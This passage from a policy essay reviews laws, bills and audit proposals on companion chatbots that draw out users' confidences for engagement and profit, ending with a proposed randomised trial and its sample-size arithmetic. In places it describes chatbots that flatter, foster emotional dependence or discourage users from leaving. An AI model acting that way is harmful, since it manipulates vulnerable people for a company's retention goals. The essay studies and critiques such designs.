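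Neither Fang and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues tested reminders or referrals, so it is uncertain how well they work. Both measures also require a company to send away people it would profit from keeping. To recognise a referral that worked, the company would need to ask users later whether their problem had improved. It would also need to give their answers some weight when choosing between versions.

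## Laws, legal duties and audits

Because a company can drop its own design rules, much depends on what the law requires and what outsiders can check. Oversight can target what a chatbot says, the data from its conversations, the revenue a company earns from them, or the goal the company trains the chatbot to meet. American legislators have mostly regulated what chatbots say, and their strictest rules protect only minors. If Ines lived in New York, the state's companion law would entitle her to a notice that she was talking to a machine and, if she mentioned suicide, a referral to a crisis service.

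### Notices and crisis lines

New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), this notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. The law covers users of all ages, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

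New York's legal definition of a companion includes asking unsolicited questions about emotions, remembering past conversations and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Legislators therefore recognized such questions as part of what makes a chatbot a companion, but they let it ask an adult any number of them if it displays the notice and has a crisis protocol.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, but must tell other users only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Companies must also have a crisis protocol, remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and give them some protection from sexual content. From July 2027,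 companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, a legislative analysis, explains that anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An early version of SB 243 would have barred companion chatbots from using certain methods to entice people to use them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*. The final law omitted that provision, which came closer to addressing developers' commercial incentive than anything that remained.

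By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer people at risk of suicide to sources of help. A similar disclosure rule in the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026, except when it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine.

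Telling people that they are talking to a machine is honest, but it may not make them more guarded. Gratch and colleagues' participants feared judgment less when they thought a computer was interviewing them. But Kleinert and colleagues' participants wrote less to a partner labelled as AI and felt less close to it. Ines already knows that her chatbot isn't a person, and that may be why she chose it. She might not know who can read her message, and these notices don't have to include that information.

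### New York's ban on unsolicited emotional questions to minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors. Unlike the 2025 law, it covers any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with narrow exceptions such as customer service.

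The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. If Ines were 17, the question that version B added in the invented A/B test, "How have you been since it happened?", would probably be illegal. The law also bars flattery, encouragement to keep conversations secret, and claims that the chatbot has human emotions.

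Another New York provision bars a chatbot from using a minor's health or other personal information that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop it from using what a minor confided on Monday to seem closer to them on Tuesday. But it might also stop a chatbot from connecting a girl's remark about suicide on Monday with her question about painkillers on Tuesday. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries to make such connections. New York's provision has no exception for safety, but California's new law for minors does.

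The law's most direct reference to engagement covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore still choose models by how often minors return to them, as long as the model it chooses keeps its guardrails and avoids the other banned features.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, which is the entire value of about 147 subscribers at the hypothetical $170 each. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That order could matter more than the fine because it would take away what the company gained from the confidences.

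The law also affects adults, because a company may offer them the banned features only after checking their age. Ines would have to have her age checked or use a chatbot that never volunteers a question about her feelings. An age check could make her feel less anonymous, and perceived anonymity was the only factor that predicted intimate disclosure in *Digital Confessions*. To limit this problem, companies must offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must generally delete the information immediately after the check.

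### California's limits on memory, time and advertising

California went further on revenue and data with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is based on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

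GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. For users under 18, companies must by default turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging breaks. De Freitas and colleagues' teaser, in which a companion says it has one more thing to tell the user before they leave, would probably breach the rule on discouraging breaks.

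These limits make a child's confidences less profitable. A limit of two hours a day still allows a lot of use, but it caps what a company can gain from its most attached young users. The company also can't sell children's personal information from chats or use it to target ads, though it may show ads related to products the child mentions wanting in the same session. If a 16-year-old wrote about hating her body and then asked about running shoes, the company could advertise shoes but couldn't use what she had said about her body.

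The law is less clear about training. A company may use a child's information where necessary to "provide or maintain" a service the child requested. It might argue that training its next model maintains the service, while a prosecutor might answer that the current model works without that training.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but only if the company broke the rules on crises, default settings, notices or the chatbot's behaviour. The behaviour rules cover unlawful advertising during a chat, so families can sue over that, but this law doesn't let them sue over the sale of a child's confidences.

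SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's protections for known minors from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, minors in California will have fewer guaranteed protections during those six months than they have now.

A child may also confide less if a parent might find out. When there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes an obligation to alert parents, but the text of the law allows either option. The company should not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. It must warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of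 danger, which is fair to them, although some will respond by saying nothing.

OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to Lecher. But McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media regulation, including age checks and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. California's law contains all three, so the objection applies mainly to its age checks. It applies more strongly to New York's broad bans, which might stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager whether anything is wrong. Parental controls also have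 drawbacks, since some teenagers use a chatbot to discuss what they can't tell their parents.

### Federal bills

Bills in Congress have also concentrated on minors. The GUARD Act would require age verification and ban under-18s from AI companions. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). If the ban worked, it would remove companies' incentive to elicit confidences from minors, but minors would also lose whatever relief they get from confiding.

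Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June to regulate chatbots for children. The bill addresses privacy and emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

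The House passed a package of child safety measures on 29 June, but differences with Senate versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September, Tobey and colleagues described federal chatbot legislation as still under consideration.

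### Data protection and consumer law

Data laws protect adults more than chatbot laws do, especially in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of information about people's health, sex lives, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions, among other subjects. A company can use this information only with a justification from a short list, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the restriction also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

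These categories only partly match what people find hard to say. Ines's nausea before every shift would probably count as health information, but her hidden savings and her feelings about her husband would not. The GDPR still protects ordinary personal data, but under weaker conditions.

The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their stated purpose, which could directly restrict elicitation. If a man asked a chatbot to halve a lasagne recipe and it asked whether he was lonely, a regulator could reasonably ask why the company needed the answer. A companion app could defend the question more easily, because talking about loneliness is the purpose of the service.

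In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information, and had lacked effective age checks. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. Because the fine was for how Luka handled data and admitted users, another company could comply with the decision and still build a companion that constantly asks people about their feelings.

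The United States has no equivalent general federal law, and states have been cautious about limiting the commercial use of adults' confidences. One exception is Utah's HB 452, which bars targeted advertising by mental health chatbots, according to the Transparency Coalition, but does not cover general chatbots that people use for the same purpose. Some bills in other states would prohibit companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). California's legislature passed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) records.

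American regulators can hold companies to their promises. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. The FTC could bring a similar case if OpenAI broke its promise to keep chats from advertisers. Such enforcement makes existing promises more valuable to users, but it doesn't oblige a company to make any. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued over chatbots under data privacy and consumer protection laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

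### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to demand information from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Its *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to report how it makes money from engagement, processes what users type, and uses or shares personal information from conversations.

These are the right subjects for testing whether companies make money when users confide in their chatbots. The answers could include internal results that no outside researcher has seen. But the FTC was conducting a study, not accusing the companies of breaking the law. DLA Piper (2025) warned that staff often take years to review such information and get approval for a public report. Until the FTC publishes its findings, people outside the agency can't use the inquiry to settle the dispute.

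### Rules against manipulation and dependence

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the purpose of a chatbot's design. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these bans in force.

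These conditions are hard to meet. Asking Ines how she has been is neither deceptive nor likely to cause significant harm, even if the company kept the question because it brought users back. There would be a stronger case against a companion app that persuaded a lonely man that his friends despised him. A regulator would still have to prove that the design changed his behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm, and the trials so far have found average effects on wellbeing close to zero.

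China has addressed dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025 and issued a final version in 2026. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required providers to obtain separate consent before training models on users' conversations or sensitive information, and to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These provisions covered adults as well as minors.

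But the draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. Companies would have to examine confidences closely to do this, and a state that already monitors online speech would gain another source of information about people. A rule against seeking dependence could protect users without these assessments if inspectors examined companies' training records instead.

Colorado's law also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Under rules that the state's attorney general proposed in August, a company's testing, monitoring and documentation would be considered in judging whether it had complied.

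The table compares the main rules by how far they reach the incentive to elicit confidences.

| Rule | Who is covered | Personal questions | Advertising based on chats | Training for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law; California's SB 243 | All users | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| New York's 2026 law | Minors, and adults until an age check | Bars unsolicited questions about emotions | No specific limit | Limited only if engagement overrides guardrails |
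| California's Adam's Law | Minors | Bars encouraging emotional reliance | Bars targeting with personal information | No direct limit |
| GDPR | All users | Personal data must be necessary for the purpose | Needs a legal basis | Needs a legal basis if it uses personal data |
| EU AI Act | All users | Bars significantly harmful manipulation | Same test | Same test |
| China's 2025 draft | All users | No direct limit | No specific limit | Bars dependence as a design goal |

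More rules are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states, and has columns for restrictions on engagement optimisation, training and advertising. American laws that control what chatbots say may face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) raises this concern about repeated notices and compulsory reports on what users say. A limit on using confidences to choose ads might be easier to defend than a ban on chatbots asking about feelings, though companies could challenge the limit too.

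### A duty of loyalty

Legislators could require companies to act in the interests of people who confide in them, instead of listing forbidden questions and uses. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that some online companies resemble lawyers, doctors and other fiduciaries, because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't see how the companies use what they learn. He concluded that these companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

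Under Balkin's proposal, a company could still charge for its service and show ads, but it could not invite people's trust and then use what they revealed against them. If Ines wrote about her secret savings, a loyal company could use the message to help her make a budget, but it could not use her fear of divorce to sell her an expensive loan. The duty could also cover the chatbot's design, so that a company would have to justify a personal question by its benefit to Ines rather than its effect on return visits.

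Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticised the idea that companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that corporate directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A company that earns its money by collecting data and holding people's attention has a constant conflict with its users' interests. A doctor's interests may sometimes conflict with a patient's, but medicine doesn't depend on keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen feared that courts would resolve the conflict by making the duty to users very weak, and that the proposal would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their advertising.

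Balkin replied that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute required companies to be loyal to users, shareholders could not demand that directors violate it. This seems a good answer to the legal part of the objection, since companies already obey pollution and safety laws that reduce profits.

A judge could easily see that selling Ines's secret was disloyal, but would find it much harder to judge version B's personal question without the company's test results, which showed that the question raised return visits. A duty of loyalty would therefore work better if the law named some clear breaches, such as targeting ads with confidences or rewarding a model for extracting them, and required companies to keep records of why they chose each version.

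### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman has urged lawmakers to protect conversations with AI as they protect conversations with doctors and lawyers. In a July 2025 podcast interview with the comedian Theo Von, he said that people, especially young people, tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that OpenAI could have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit. He thought this was wrong and wanted "the same concept of privacy" that people have with a therapist.

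A privilege would help Ines if her husband's lawyers wanted her chats. It could also reassure people who need help but fear that their words will be used in a custody dispute. The Supreme Court used a similar argument to justify the privilege for psychotherapy.

But every privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence, proposed that a privilege should exist only if the communication was confidential, confidentiality was essential to the relationship, society wanted to foster that relationship, and disclosure would do more harm than good. Conversations with chatbots don't clearly meet these conditions, since it is debatable whether society should encourage people to depend on a commercial chatbot. A broad privilege would also cover someone planning a fraud or tracking a former partner, unless the law made exceptions.

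OpenAI could benefit from a privilege, which could spare it the cost and embarrassment of handing over conversations, as it had to do in the copyright case, and could make its product more attractive. Families suing over suicides rely on chat histories, so lawmakers would have to ensure that the privilege belonged to users and their estates, and that a company could not invoke it to hide its own conduct.

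More importantly, a privilege would restrain courts and litigants but not the provider. OpenAI could still store Ines's message, let authorised staff read it and, if she hadn't opted out, train on it. If people confided more because they felt safer from courts, the company would have more confidences to use. Therapists have a separate duty of confidentiality that guards against such use.

A legislature could combine the two protections by granting the privilege only to conversations that the provider does not use for advertising or training and that its staff cannot ordinarily read. Companies that wanted to advertise the privilege would then have to give up some of the commercial value of those conversations.

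### What existing audits would examine

None of these laws would show whether a company's chatbot draws out confidences because it is profitable. The new audits required by Adam's Law in California come closest. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it is the only US law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

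A company must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it releases its first chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. Auditors can see the documents they reasonably need. In at least one of the law's two alternative versions, they must certify their findings under penalty of perjury. The company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter summary. Any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

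These audits will check whether a company follows the child safety rules. An auditor could confirm that memory is off by default without learning why the company chose one version of its model over another. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are also exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many companion apps, which have the strongest reason to encourage intimacy.

### An audit of the incentive itself

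An audit designed to settle the dispute would need internal records to show what the company had tried to achieve and new experiments to show how its chatbot affects people.

Auditors should begin with optimisation metrics, the numbers a company tries to raise or lower when it trains and selects models. They would need to know what each reward model predicts, how much weight it has, and whether any signal measures return visits, conversation length or disclosure. They should also see the targets that managers set for product teams, because a team can try to increase daily users even if the reward model doesn't count them.

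A/B test records would be even more useful. For every version that reached users over, say, two years, auditors should see what the company measured and why it released or rejected that version. If a more inquisitive version increased retention but the company rejected it because testers found it intrusive, that would be good evidence that the company had resisted the incentive.

Auditors could sample replies from the chatbot versions a company selected and those it rejected, and grade them for personal questions, claims of feeling and invitations to return. If the company had selected the more intimate version far more often than chance would predict, its selection process would favour intimacy, whether or not anyone intended it. Other differences between versions could explain part of the pattern, so the audit would also need experiments that changed one thing at a time.

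In one such trial, outside researchers would invite users to join a study of chatbot styles and randomly assign them to two versions of the same model. One would answer normally, and the other would ask one extra personal question when a conversation touched on the user's life. The researchers would compare how many conversations in each group included something personal the user had disclosed. They would also measure whether people got the help they wanted, whether they later regretted what they had said, and how many kept using the chatbot and paying for it.

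The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 20% of conversations with the normal version contain a personal disclosure, and they want to know whether the extra question raises this to 23%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding the three-point rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

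n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle part measures how much results vary from one conversation to another, and the last part is the square of the difference. The researchers need about 3,000 conversations per group, each from a different person. They would need far more conversations to detect a smaller difference, because the difference is squared.

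| What the trial should detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rise in disclosure from 20% to 23% | about 2,940 |
| Rise in disclosure from 20% to 21% | about 25,600 |
| Rise from 20% to 23%, if automatic labels are right 79% of the time | about 11,500 |
| Fall in monthly churn from 10% to 8.2% | about 4,000 |

The third row is based on the accuracy that Karnam and colleagues found when they checked their personal data labels, and on the assumption that the software errs equally often in both directions. These errors shrink the apparent difference from 3 percentage points to about 1.7, so better labels would greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs to recruit.

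The last row connects disclosure to money. In the invented subscription example, a company whose users doubled their messages would break even if monthly churn fell from 10% to about 8.2%. A trial with 4,000 subscribers in each group could probably detect that drop. If disclosure rose but churn didn't change, the case that confiding makes that subscription more profitable would be much weaker, at least over the length of the trial.

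Researchers could recruit fewer people by collecting several conversations from each, but they couldn't treat those conversations as independent, because someone who confides once is more likely to confide again. If each person contributes ten conversations, and the correlation between conversations from the same person is 0.2, the number of conversations needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group would then need about 8,200 conversations from 820 people.

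A company with millions of users could run such a trial in days. Outside researchers would find it much harder and might be unable to change a commercial model at all, so a regulator would have to require the company to provide both versions. The researchers should choose which outcomes to measure and publish their plan before the trial begins. Otherwise the company could emphasise whichever result looked best.

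Privacy is the hardest part of the design, because a person or a program has to identify confidences before anyone can study them. Participants should know in advance that researchers will study their conversations, although this may make them more guarded. Software could grade the messages on the company's servers and release only totals, while auditors check its accuracy on conversations that participants have separately agreed to share. People in an acute crisis should receive the ordinary safety response and no experimental question.

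The FTC can already demand the internal records, as its 2025 orders show, but demanding documents does not make a company run a randomised trial. State legislators could add such a trial to the audits that California has introduced, and could apply it to smaller companion apps by letting several companies share an auditor and a testing method. Each app would still need enough participants of its own, because an average across several apps could hide one that was unusually good at getting lonely people to talk.
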